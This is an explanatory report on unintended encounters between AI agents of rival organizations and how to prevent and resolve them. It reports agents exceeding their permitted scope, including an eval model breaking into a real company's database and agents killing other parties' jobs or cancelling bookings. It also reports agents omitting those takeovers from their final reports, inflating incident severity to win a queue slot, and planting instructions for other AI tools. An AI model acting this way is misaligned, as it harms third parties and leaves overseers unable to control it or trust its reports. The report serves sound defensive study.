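# Resolving unintended encounters between AI agents of rival organizations

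## What an unintended encounter is and why rivals find it hard to resolve

An unintended encounter occurs when one organization's AI agent comes into contact with another organization's agent or computer systems, and at least one of the organizations did not plan it. Companies and governments now run many agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents trade, write software and search networks in places where other organizations' agents do the same. The organizations involved may be competitors or hostile states, or they may never have heard of each other.

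In a 2026 case, Anthropic gave its AI model Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill in which the player breaks into a machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The target was a fictional company, but the outside firm that built the exercise had given it a name that matched a real company's website, and a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company, broke in, took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four separate runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

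Anthropic learned of it only in late July, when it searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The search also found intrusions at two more organizations, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

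### Terms

In this report, an *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems as well as on text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the model reads the result. The loop repeats until the task ends.

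The *deployer* is the organization that runs an agent and is responsible for it, whether or not it built the model. Anthropic was both builder and deployer in the case above. A bank that runs a customer-service agent on another company's model is only the deployer, but it is still the organization to contact when the agent misbehaves.

*Escalation* is a sequence in which each side's response makes the other's next response more harmful or more costly. It requires neither malice nor much intelligence. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other's prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the cheapest competing offer, presumably to undercut it. The other charged 1.270589 times the cheapest offer, possibly because that seller did not own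 a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each daily round therefore raised the price by nearly 27 percent (0.9963 × 1.270589 is about 1.266), and it reached $23,698,655.93 within weeks. These programs followed fixed rules and do not meet the definition of an agent, but the loop works the same way between parties that can reason.

*Deconfliction* means arrangements that keep the operations of parties who do not share aims from colliding. It requires much less than cooperation. Two companies can compete for the same customers and still agree that their agents will leave each other's running jobs alone.

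*Attribution* means establishing which agent acted, who deployed it, and whether the deployer intended the action. Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for assigning causal responsibility. The wider sense is more useful between rivals, because the injured side's response usually depends on what the deployer intended.

### Where encounters happen

The number of possible encounters grows faster than the number of agents. The n systems in one environment form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Chiodo and Müller build on this quadratic growth when they propose registers and licences for automated systems. Most pairs never meet, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the number that do. Nobody has a better count because no comprehensive register of deployed systems exists.

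Negotiation and trade is the most ordinary setting for unintended encounters. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, and Reid and colleagues note that the supplier's side is, for now, human. Once a supplier uses its own agent, two agents are bargaining, and Walmart might not know it. Reid and colleagues warn that deployers who expected a person at the other end may wrongly believe they govern the whole system. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, would extend agent bargaining to copyright, with agents negotiating access and payment for creators and users.

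Agents also meet when they need the same computing resources. *ClashBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent's task conflicts with work that another party already has running. In its default condition, agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs, and they frequently disrupted the other party's work anyway. They often told their user about the conflict while resolving it themselves, without waiting for permission. An encounter can therefore surprise both deployers even when one agent has described it in its log.

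The third setting is network probing, the search for ways into computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately open and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left malicious instructions where it expected other organizations' AI tools to read and obey them. If they had, the intrusion would have become an encounter between agents.

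The fourth setting is state and military systems, where the evidence comes mostly from simulation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, summarize a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models directed eight nation-states. All five models showed some form of escalation, even with neutral starting conditions and peaceful options available. Chiodo and Müller note that the parties in military encounters are at least known and identifiable, while everyday encounters are more hidden. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this helps much. It predicts that non-great-power conflicts will put more AI systems in situations with high stakes and little time, and that outside monitors will struggle both to see failures there and to trace them to an AI system. Even when monitors know which government owns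 a system, they may not know whether that government ordered what the system did.

### Accident, attack, miscoordination and collusion

An unintended encounter can leave the same traces as an attack. If the company in the opening case had looked at its records, it would have found that an intruder had exploited its weaknesses, collected credentials and got into its database. Unlike an attacker, the deployer in an unintended encounter does not want its agent inside the other organization's systems, and often does not know it is there. AISI similarly distinguishes people who deliberately misuse models from agents that take unintended action beyond their authorized scope.

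An encounter can be unintended by the deployer even when the agent knows it is breaking into somebody's real system. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the prompt had told the model it had no internet access. More than a month later, Anthropic revised that view, finding that the models had pursued the task recklessly and shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the opening case, correctly recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable, and it almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead far less often.

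Miscoordination is a failure between agents whose aims are compatible. Hammond and colleagues tested it with two models, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, which had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. Drivers yield to the right under one convention and to the left under the other. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. The drivers could solve this by communicating, because both want the ambulance to get through and neither gains by lying about which way it will turn. Communication is less reliable between rivals, because the same announcement might be a bluff.

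Hammond and colleagues use the word *conflict* only for agents with different but overlapping aims. It covers any outcome the parties could have replaced with one that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. By this definition, two agents that keep shutting down each other's jobs on a shared server are in conflict if taking turns would have been better for both, even if their deployers bear each other no ill will.

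In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017; adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two sellers. Remedies can create the same risk, because competitors' agents could use a channel for settling collisions to agree on prices. The categories also overlap in practice. One agent in the AISI exercise left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI ran all of these agents, but the method does not require a common deployer.

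### What rivalry adds

Rivals find unintended encounters hard to resolve mainly because no one can read both agents' logs and switch both agents off, as a manager could if both belonged to one company.

Each side knows its own agent's instructions but sees only the other agent's actions. Reid and colleagues observe that each organization keeps its own logs, identity checks and monitoring, which do not work together unless the parties have built shared infrastructure. Agents that lack information about each other can become suspicious. In an Anthropic software-migration experiment, agents that did not know of each other at the start concluded that rivals were interfering on purpose, as the news site Machine described in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). People can make the same inference, and an explanation from the other side may not change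 their minds, since an honest deployer and an attacker would both write "It was only a test." Hammond and colleagues name such uncertainty and the inability to make credible promises as major causes of damaging conflict.

Opening the logs would help, but they may contain customer data, commercial strategy or a list of security weaknesses, and an admission that one's agent entered a competitor's database could become evidence in a lawsuit. Reid and colleagues expect reputational worries to continue to keep failures out of public incident databases. Anthropic and AISI did publish their incidents and contact affected parties, but testing models for dangerous behavior is part of their public work. A trading firm whose agent had accidentally entered a competitor's order system would gain less from disclosing it. Because most of the known cases were disclosed voluntarily, they are of little use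 in estimating how many others there have been.

Rivals also lack a common superior who can order both to stop. Reid and colleagues contrast three arrangements: one organization governs every agent, several organizations accept shared rules, or agents meet in the open with no central authority. The second works well in international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both sides work within one framework. Agents on the open internet often have no such framework. Even where organizations do have an agreement, one of them cannot reverse a payment or recall data on its own once the other has received it. It has to ask, invoke a contract or go to court, all of which happen at human speed.

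AI agents can act faster than people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. That assumption fails in markets, where programs can react to each other in fractions of a second. The intrusions of 2026, however, lasted long enough for people to phone each other, had anyone known there was a reason to. Anthropic's runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the AISI activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. Once an alert went off at AISI, its staff stopped every run within an hour. For encounters of this type, late discovery seems to have been a bigger obstacle than speed.

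### The order of work

Rivals need to agree before any encounter on how to identify agents, what those agents may access or change, and whom to call, because they will find it hard to agree once a dispute has begun. The next step is detection, which took Anthropic months.

The next step is to pause. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a set limit. It can act early because no one has to decide who is at fault first. The agents may then be able to end the encounter through a *stand-down*, in which an agent halts its contested actions, either by its own choice or on its deployer's order.

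Attribution comes after the pause because it is slow. Anthropic had its own models' complete transcripts and still changed its account of their conduct, and an outside party would have had much less evidence. Contact with the other organization should not wait for full attribution and can begin as soon as a deployer knows whom its agent has affected. Contact should preferably go through an *incident channel*, a contact route that organizations or states agree on in advance for urgent questions and warnings. Anthropic notified the affected organizations three days after identifying the first incidents, when much about the models' behavior was still unclear. Repairing the damage, and any argument about who pays for it, comes last.

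States face the same sequence with fewer institutions to help them. They rely more on *confidence-building measures*, which are steps short of a treaty that lower the risk of one side misreading another. Examples include notification and a shared code of conduct.

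## How an ordinary encounter turns into a conflict

An encounter between agents can become a conflict even when neither deployer wants one and neither agent has malfunctioned. The known cases and experiments point to three mechanisms: feedback between simple rules, competition for a resource, and misread intent. One encounter can involve all three, but they have different remedies.

### Feedback between simple rules

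The two Amazon booksellers of 2011 are the clearest example, because an outsider worked out both of their rules. The biologist Michael Eisen described the case in a blog post, now in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). He heard about the prices when a colleague in his lab tried to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91. Eisen began checking the page obsessively.

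Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Either rule works well enough against a seller whose price doesn't change, but together they multiply the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) every round.

A book that starts at $100 therefore costs $126.84 after one round and $160.89 after two. After ten rounds it costs about $1,078, which is high but not unheard of for an out-of-print textbook. It passes $1 million in round 39 and $23 million in round 52. (Chiodo and Müller give profnath's factor as 0.9963, but this seems to be a misprint. Ten rounds at 0.9983 take the first prices that Eisen saw to within $100 of the peak, while 0.9963 falls about $470,000 short.)

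The price grows whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. To prevent that, profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21 percent, which no seller who only wants to be slightly cheaper would do. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program alone.

A price cap in either program would have stopped the loop without either seller knowing about the other. A cap of 50 percent above the starting price, for example, would have taken effect in round two. Neither program had one. The loop ended on April 19, the day after the peak, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's price followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's, so its rule was apparently still running.

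Chiodo and Müller compare such loops to a dinner party where the host's culture required keeping a guest's plate full and the guest's culture considered it rude to leave food. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until one of the researchers, who was also there, explained each one's rule to the other. Each round between the booksellers took a day, so someone had time to step in. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs amplified each other's moves within minutes, leaving much less time to intervene.

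### Competition for a resource

Agents can also come into conflict over a resource. *ClashBench*, published in September 2026, tests this situation. Each of its 268 cases starts with a program doing useful work. The researchers then give an agent a new task that needs the same resource, such as disk space, a network port or memory on a graphics chip. Twenty cases involve everyday resources like meeting rooms and restaurant reservations.

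Two tasks conflict over a resource with a fixed capacity when the existing task's use plus the new task's need exceeds the total. They conflict over a resource that only one program can hold, such as a port, whenever both need it. The researchers checked that the new task succeeded when the resource was free, had trouble while the existing program held it, and succeeded again after its release. This ruled out cases in which the new task itself was broken.

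The agent is technically able to stop the existing program, but it does not know who owns the program or whether it has permission to interfere. The researchers consider an agent well behaved if it looks for a way to do its task without harming the existing program and, if there is none, explains the conflict and lets its user decide.

Researchers ran 17 models through three agent programs (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), which connect a model to the tools it uses. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent finished its task and the existing task failed. Agents deliberately interfered in more runs, 57.1 percent, but the interference did not always succeed. Across combinations of model and program, takeover rates ranged from 25.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 percent for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code.

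In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found the graphics chip occupied by a program serving another model. It shut the program down and told the user training was under way. In another, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for a client meeting. The only suitable room was reserved for a recurring team meeting, so the agent cancelled the team meeting and reported the booking as a success.

In 31.9 percent of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. If this happened between two companies, the injured company would find its job terminated without explanation, and the other company's staff would not know to provide one.

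Telling agents to leave other tasks alone helped only a little. One version of the test described the machine as shared and asked the agent to "avoid affecting existing processes or workloads." This lowered deliberate interference by 6.93 percentage points and successful takeovers by 5.85 points, but takeovers still occurred in 38.2 percent of runs. Giving agents permission to stop local processes raised takeovers by 6.05 points. Neither instruction much changed how often agents noticed the conflict. The request to protect other tasks also did not make agents more candid in their final reports, about a third of which still left out the takeover.

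The type of resource mattered more. Agents interfered deliberately in 84.0 percent of runs when two tasks needed the same name, path or port, but in only 27.3 percent when sharing would just have slowed the tasks down. The agent program also mattered, because when the same model handled the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, it interfered in one but not the other 17.9 percent of the time. So a company that knows which model its competitor uses still cannot be sure how the competitor's agent will act.

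*ClashBench* measures only the newcomer's first action, because the existing program cannot respond. Suppose a second agent were responsible for keeping that program running. It would find the program stopped and restart it, which would take the resource back and break the newcomer's job. The newcomer might then write a script that stops the program every time it restarts. Both agents would only be trying to finish legitimate tasks, but each repair would look like an attack to the other side.

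Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put two agents in competition. Each prepared a software release using the same limited pool of machines. Each could cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own. An agent that played well could finish by round 10 of 12 without touching the other's work.

In the competitive version, an agent's reward was 50 + (own score − rival's score)/2. An agent stuck at 0 points against a rival with 100 receives a reward of 0. If it ruins the rival's release, both have 0 points and its reward rises to 50, even though it has finished nothing. Many ordinary business instructions, such as to beat a competitor's delivery time, reward an agent in a similar way.

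Kanchi varied this reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the rival, and whether the list also described the consequence. The agents had the same tools throughout. They never interfered when the action was missing from the list. When the list included the action and described its consequence, and the reward was competitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When each agent's reward depended only on its own result, the numbers fell to 3, 6 and 0. However, the agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any run, so it is unclear whether these agents gave up an honest route that they could have completed.

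Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of their 100 runs. They usually gave harm or unfairness as the reason, and less often the limits of their assignment. The result is encouraging, but each condition had only 10 to 20 runs, and Opus 5.5 may have realized it was being tested.

The results suggest that an agent may interfere because another program blocks its task or because it can earn a competitive reward. In *ClashBench*, there was no competitive reward, but the other program blocked the task. In Kanchi's release experiment, there was a legitimate way to finish, and most of the interference came from the competitive reward. Agents of rival companies will sometimes have both reasons.

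An agent can also harm a rival without touching anything that belongs to it. In Kanchi's other test environment, two agents handled security incidents and needed the same slot, which went to the more severe incident. An agent could take the slot by exaggerating its own incident's severity. In one run, this made the other agent miss its deadline, even though a software guard had blocked all direct interference. This kind of harm may be more relevant between companies, since an agent will rarely control a competitor's jobs but may well wait in the same queue.

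Queues can fail even if no agent cheats. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents soon wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. It makes sense for a single agent to ask more often when it is not getting through, but when all of them do it, they mostly block one another.

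Anthropic attributes failures like this to the tendency of agents that run on the same model to do the same thing in the same situation, even when they have many options. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop." This is worrying because, in *ClashBench*, clashes over names led to more deliberate interference than any other kind. Agents from different companies will have different instructions and often different models, so Anthropic expects them to vary more than its own did. But they may still make the same choice if the situation has an obvious best answer. Chiodo and Müller imagine the systems of several electricity companies each calculating that 2 a.m. is the best time to switch on customers' devices, and destabilizing the grid by all doing so at once.

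### Misread intent

When an agent's work fails, it has to find an explanation before it can respond. The cause could be a bug, a rule it does not know about, another agent's mistake or an attack. If the agent wrongly concludes that it was attacked, it may retaliate. The other side, which did nothing hostile, sees an unprovoked attack and now has a good reason to retaliate. The first agent will then take that retaliation as proof that it was right.

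Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, recorded an early case of such a misreading in a simulated vending-machine business. In the worst of five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and could not restock the machine. It also misremembered the rules, concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 daily fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and it often managed the business well in its other runs. But the same sequence could easily recur with a better model if errors in its own records made a routine charge look like wrongdoing.

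Game theorists have used the *iterated prisoner's dilemma* to study how misunderstandings spread. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Tit-for-tat works badly when moves can go wrong. Suppose both players use it, and an error turns player A's cooperation into a defection in round 5. In round 6, player B defects in response, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 7, A defects because B just did, and B cooperates. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another error ends the cycle or makes it worse. If each move has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, at least one error will occur in an average of 19 percent of rounds (1 −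 0.9²), so the first is likely to come early.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had language models play this game for 30 rounds with that error rate. In one game without communication, both players cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Their moves then stopped matching, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they ended up defecting every round until the game ended.

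Letting the players send messages raised the chance that they would return to cooperation after a mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22, but more than three-quarters of the time they still did not recover. Players instructed to deceive broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, and their messages were almost useless for predicting what they would do next. These results all come from one small model, Gemma-3-12B, and larger models may recover more easily.

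*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses two ways to help a strategy like tit-for-tat handle errors. These are generosity, or letting some defections go unpunished, and contrition, or accepting punishment without retaliating when one's own error provoked it. Contrition is hard to apply to the intrusions of 2026, because a deployer has to know about its agent's error before it can accept the blame, and Anthropic took months to find out.

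It is unclear whether AI agents are usually as suspicious as those in Anthropic's software-migration experiment. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a bias that would make agents quicker to blame each other. In its experiment, models judged the same ambiguous failure twice, once in the role of the agent responsible and once as an outside auditor. They sometimes blamed circumstances in the first role and the agent in the second. After a collision, two agents with this bias would each excuse their own actions and blame the other agent. But the bias was weaker in more capable models and appeared in only about 5 percent of cases with GPT-5.1.

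Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that a language model attributed actions to malice less often than people did. They had the model, Gemma 4 12B, explain why an employee in a story had reported colleagues' misconduct or kept quiet about it, and compared its answers with those of 201 people in an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 percent of the model's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55 to 93 percent of the model's answers mentioned such a motive.

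The result suggests that models may be charitable until the context gives them a reason not to be, although judging a person in a story is very different from dealing with an agent that has just deleted one's work. Instructions that describe the other party as a competitor already give an agent such a reason. If models do behave this way, deployers could lower the risk of conflict by telling their agents that strangers on a shared system are probably doing their own jobs.

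### What the tests leave out

In almost all of these experiments, one team of researchers ran the agents on one machine or in one simulated system. *ClashBench* describes itself as a stress test and warns against using it to estimate how often such incidents happen. The 44.5 percent figure is probably too high for rival organizations, because a company's agent normally can't shut down programs on a competitor's servers. The 20 everyday cases are a better guide, since strangers do compete for rooms and reservations. Agents completed a takeover in 26.9 percent of runs in those cases.

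In other ways, the experiments may make conflict look too mild. The existing program in *ClashBench* cannot retaliate, and none of the agents had a history of disputes with the other party. Most importantly, the researchers could read every log and stop every agent, which nobody can do when the agents belong to rival organizations. The experiments show how a conflict can start, but they are much weaker evidence about how long one would last between companies that cannot see each other's instructions.

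The models are also changing quickly. *ClashBench* did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, the two models that never interfered in Kanchi's tests, so it does not show whether they would be as restrained when another program is actually blocking their task.

Restraint would not be enough if agents are bad at resolving conflicts, and *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that they often are. This benchmark, published in October, tests ability, while *ClashBench* tests what agents are inclined to do. Each of the 600 tasks in *CLASHarness* tells the agent that other agents have made contradictory claims, for example about whether a new version of some software is working. The agent has to find out what is true and, in many tasks, then fix the problem. The best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, met all the requirements in 28.7 percent of tasks.

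Lai and colleagues used 20 scenarios, including controls, to compare how well models investigate a conflict with how well they resolve one. Models passed 28.1 percent of tasks when they only had to investigate and 11.0 percent when they also had to fix the conflict. With so few scenarios, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The other agents in this benchmark are just recorded messages and files. A live rival could change its story or act while the agent was still investigating, which would probably make the task harder.

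The models were especially bad at finishing up. Even the best ones failed more than 58 percent of closing steps, and they often forgot to release a lock, which is a marker that reserves a shared resource for one user. A forgotten lock can start the next conflict, because another agent may take it for a deliberate attempt to keep others out. An agent may also make the opposite mistake and assume that any lock in its path is a leftover. One agent in *ClashBench* did this when it deleted a lock that another program was still using and took over that program's work.

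## Preparing before agents meet: identity, permitted scope and contact points

Other organizations are less likely to misread an agent if it carries its owner's name and contact details. Before releasing an agent, a deployer should decide how other organizations can identify its owner, what the agent is allowed to do, and who will respond to complaints. The deployer can decide most of this alone, but an identifier only helps if the other side checks it.

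### Proving who deployed an agent

Programs that visit websites usually identify themselves by a line of text, called a user-agent string, or by their network address. Anyone can copy the text. The address often belongs to a cloud company that rents its machines to many customers, so it may identify the cloud company instead of the customer running the program. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests instead. The proposal is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and it may still change.

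The design uses a pair of keys. The deployer signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent wants to look up the price of a server on a seller's website:

1. Key: The manufacturer creates the pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its own website.
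2. Signature: The agent's software adds three lines of data to the request. One is the signature. Another gives the address of the manufacturer's key file. The third lists what the signature covers, which key to use, and when the signature expires. The signature has to cover at least the seller's site name and the address of the key file.
3. Lookup: The seller's server reads that address, downloads the key file over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy for later requests.
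4. Check: The server tests the signature against the public key and makes sure that it has not expired. The seller's own rules then determine whether the agent gets an answer.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the manufacturer's private key signed the request, not that the manufacturer is honest, that the agent is harmless or that anybody authorized what it is doing. A deployer with a bad record can also start again at a new web address. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the system for honest clients that want websites to recognize them. The design suits unintended encounters reasonably well, since the deployer may be honest even when its agent behaves badly.

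What a signature covers and how long it lasts matter more between rivals. A minimal signature covers the seller's site but not the page, the type of request or the contents of an order. Anyone who captured the signed price lookup could therefore reuse its signature on a different request to the same seller until it expired. The signature in the draft's example lasts about three hours, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. A purchasing agent should also sign the page, the type of request and a digest of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The draft makes all three optional.

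The seller has to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise a competitor could sign with its own key, give the manufacturer's address, and have the seller blame the manufacturer. The manufacturer couldn't detect this, because the seller would never download the manufacturer's key file.

The manufacturer also has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. It can remove the key from the file, but sellers will accept the key until their stored copies of the file expire. Copies of the draft's example file last one day, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after its removal. Until then, the manufacturer would have to warn its sellers by some other means.

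### Describing an agent and its authority to spend

A signature identifies the sender but doesn't state the agent's purpose. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public file, the Signature Agent Card, that would list an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. If the card gives a rate of ten requests a minute and the seller receives 500, the seller can suspect a fault and knows whose agent sent them.

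The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, uses a similar file for agents that work with each other. Its Agent Card names the organization that provides the agent and lists the agent's skills, message address and accepted login methods. The manufacturer's agent would read the seller's card, find a skill such as quoting prices, log in and send its request as a task. The seller can sign the card so that others can detect tampering, but a signed card can still be inaccurate. Listing refunds as a skill also does not oblige the seller to pay them.

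Two agents can also read the same message differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on March 7, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on July 3. Reid and colleagues suggest that the organizations agree in advance on what important terms mean, and that both agents restate the terms in a structured form before either commits.

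Payment protocols add proof that somebody authorized a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with signed documents called mandates. In the first version, from September 2025, the seller signs a mandate for a particular basket at a particular price, and a buyer who is present then signs it too. A buyer who will be absent signs a mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may complete any purchase that meets them. The seller then has evidence that the buyer agreed to those conditions, which would help both sides in a later dispute over the order.

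A mandate can still be out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware and realizes, days into the negotiation, that it meant $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A signed mandate for $20,000 would not have prevented this, and might have made the purchase harder to contest because the seller could point to the signature. The agent needs to check its authority again right before it commits, and mandates should expire quickly.

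### Identifying one agent among thousands

A company may run thousands of agents, so a seller with a complaint needs to say which one it means. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it.

Signed requests do not go that far, because they identify only the address of a key file. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and key files for agents that a developer wants to tell apart, but this would be laborious for agents that exist for only an hour. It would be simpler to add a run number to each request and have the signature cover it, which the draft permits. The number would mean nothing to the seller, but the deployer could use it to find the right log.

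A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), treats identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems that would link actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. The proposals include certifying an agent's properties, giving agent traffic its own channels, and building ways to undo an agent's actions. Reid and colleagues discuss another of these proposals, the commitment device, which lets an agent make a promise that others can enforce. For example, two companies with no reason to trust each other could trade using a smart contract, a program that releases a payment automatically once certain conditions hold.

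Reid and colleagues also discuss reputation systems, which record how an agent has behaved toward others. These depend on lasting identities, since an agent that cheats could otherwise return under a new name. Much of this infrastructure is still only proposed. Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems may tie customers to a single vendor, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' systems work together.

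### Writing down what the agent may do

The deployer should list the systems an agent may use, what it may do in each, and what it may never do. The list should give exact web addresses and accounts, because a name can mislead an agent. This happened in Anthropic's hacking exercise, where the prompt set no limits on targets.

A list of allowed systems is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can anticipate every system an agent might find. Reid and colleagues recommend restricting an agent to the tools and services it is designed to use. Software should enforce the restriction, because *ClashBench* found that written instructions alone are weak. If the agent's login doesn't let it cancel another customer's order, it matters much less whether the agent follows an instruction not to cancel one.

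Reid and colleagues observe that risk assessors are reluctant to approve an agent when nobody can list everything it might do, so companies usually narrow its job until they can. But strict limits make an agent less useful. For example, a purchasing agent that can deal only with approved suppliers can't find a cheaper one elsewhere. The deployer could let the agent search widely but buy only from approved suppliers, and have a person approve each new one.

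Searching is also risky because web pages can contain instructions meant for agents. Riegler and Gautam, cited by Reid and colleagues, found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. One defense is to have a separate agent read outside pages and paraphrase them for the purchasing agent. The reading agent has no permission to act, so a planted instruction that misleads it can't directly trigger a purchase.

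Spending limits should apply to both single orders and totals. An agent limited only to $500 per order can spend $50,000 in 100 orders. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a person's approval above a certain value, and a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final. The buyer can introduce approval on its own, but a cooling-off period needs the agreement of the seller or the marketplace. Approval slows the agent down, so the threshold should depend on how much the company can afford to lose before somebody notices.

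The deployer also has to decide what the agent does when it meets a party it cannot identify. Refusing all contact would be safest, but it would rule out many ordinary sellers, because most do not yet digitally sign anything. A reasonable default is to let the agent read public information and ask for a price, but not pay, share confidential data or accept new software. If the other party is blocking its task, the agent should stop and ask a person.

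The agent should also stay on the channel where the conversation began. Reid and colleagues use the term *substrate escape* for cases where another party draws an agent onto systems outside its deployer's control. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this with hidden instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. Reid and colleagues therefore advise treating links and addresses from the other party as information, never as commands. To protect confidential data, they suggest that the agent use placeholders, such as a customer number, while separate software inserts the real values only where the recipient is allowed to have them.

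Before release, the deployer can test these rules against simulated outside agents, including copies of its own agent. This is less realistic than testing with another company's real agent, and the results depend on how the deployer imagines outside agents will behave. But it takes few resources and could reveal that an agent gives away its credentials in response to a polite request.

### A contact point that a person answers

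The best model for a contact point is *security.txt*, a small text file that an organization places at a standard location on its website so that people who find a security flaw know where to report it. The 2022 specification requires only a contact, such as an email address, phone number or web form, and an expiry date. It recommends an expiry date less than a year away, so that someone has to check the details regularly.

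A similar file would be easy to set up for agents. A seller that receives a signed request already knows the web address of the key file, and could find the contact details on the same site. The Signature Agent Card could also hold them, because its fields come from an existing registry that includes one for contacts. An unsigned request doesn't lead the seller to either source, so the seller may have to start by contacting the cloud company that owns the network address the request came from.

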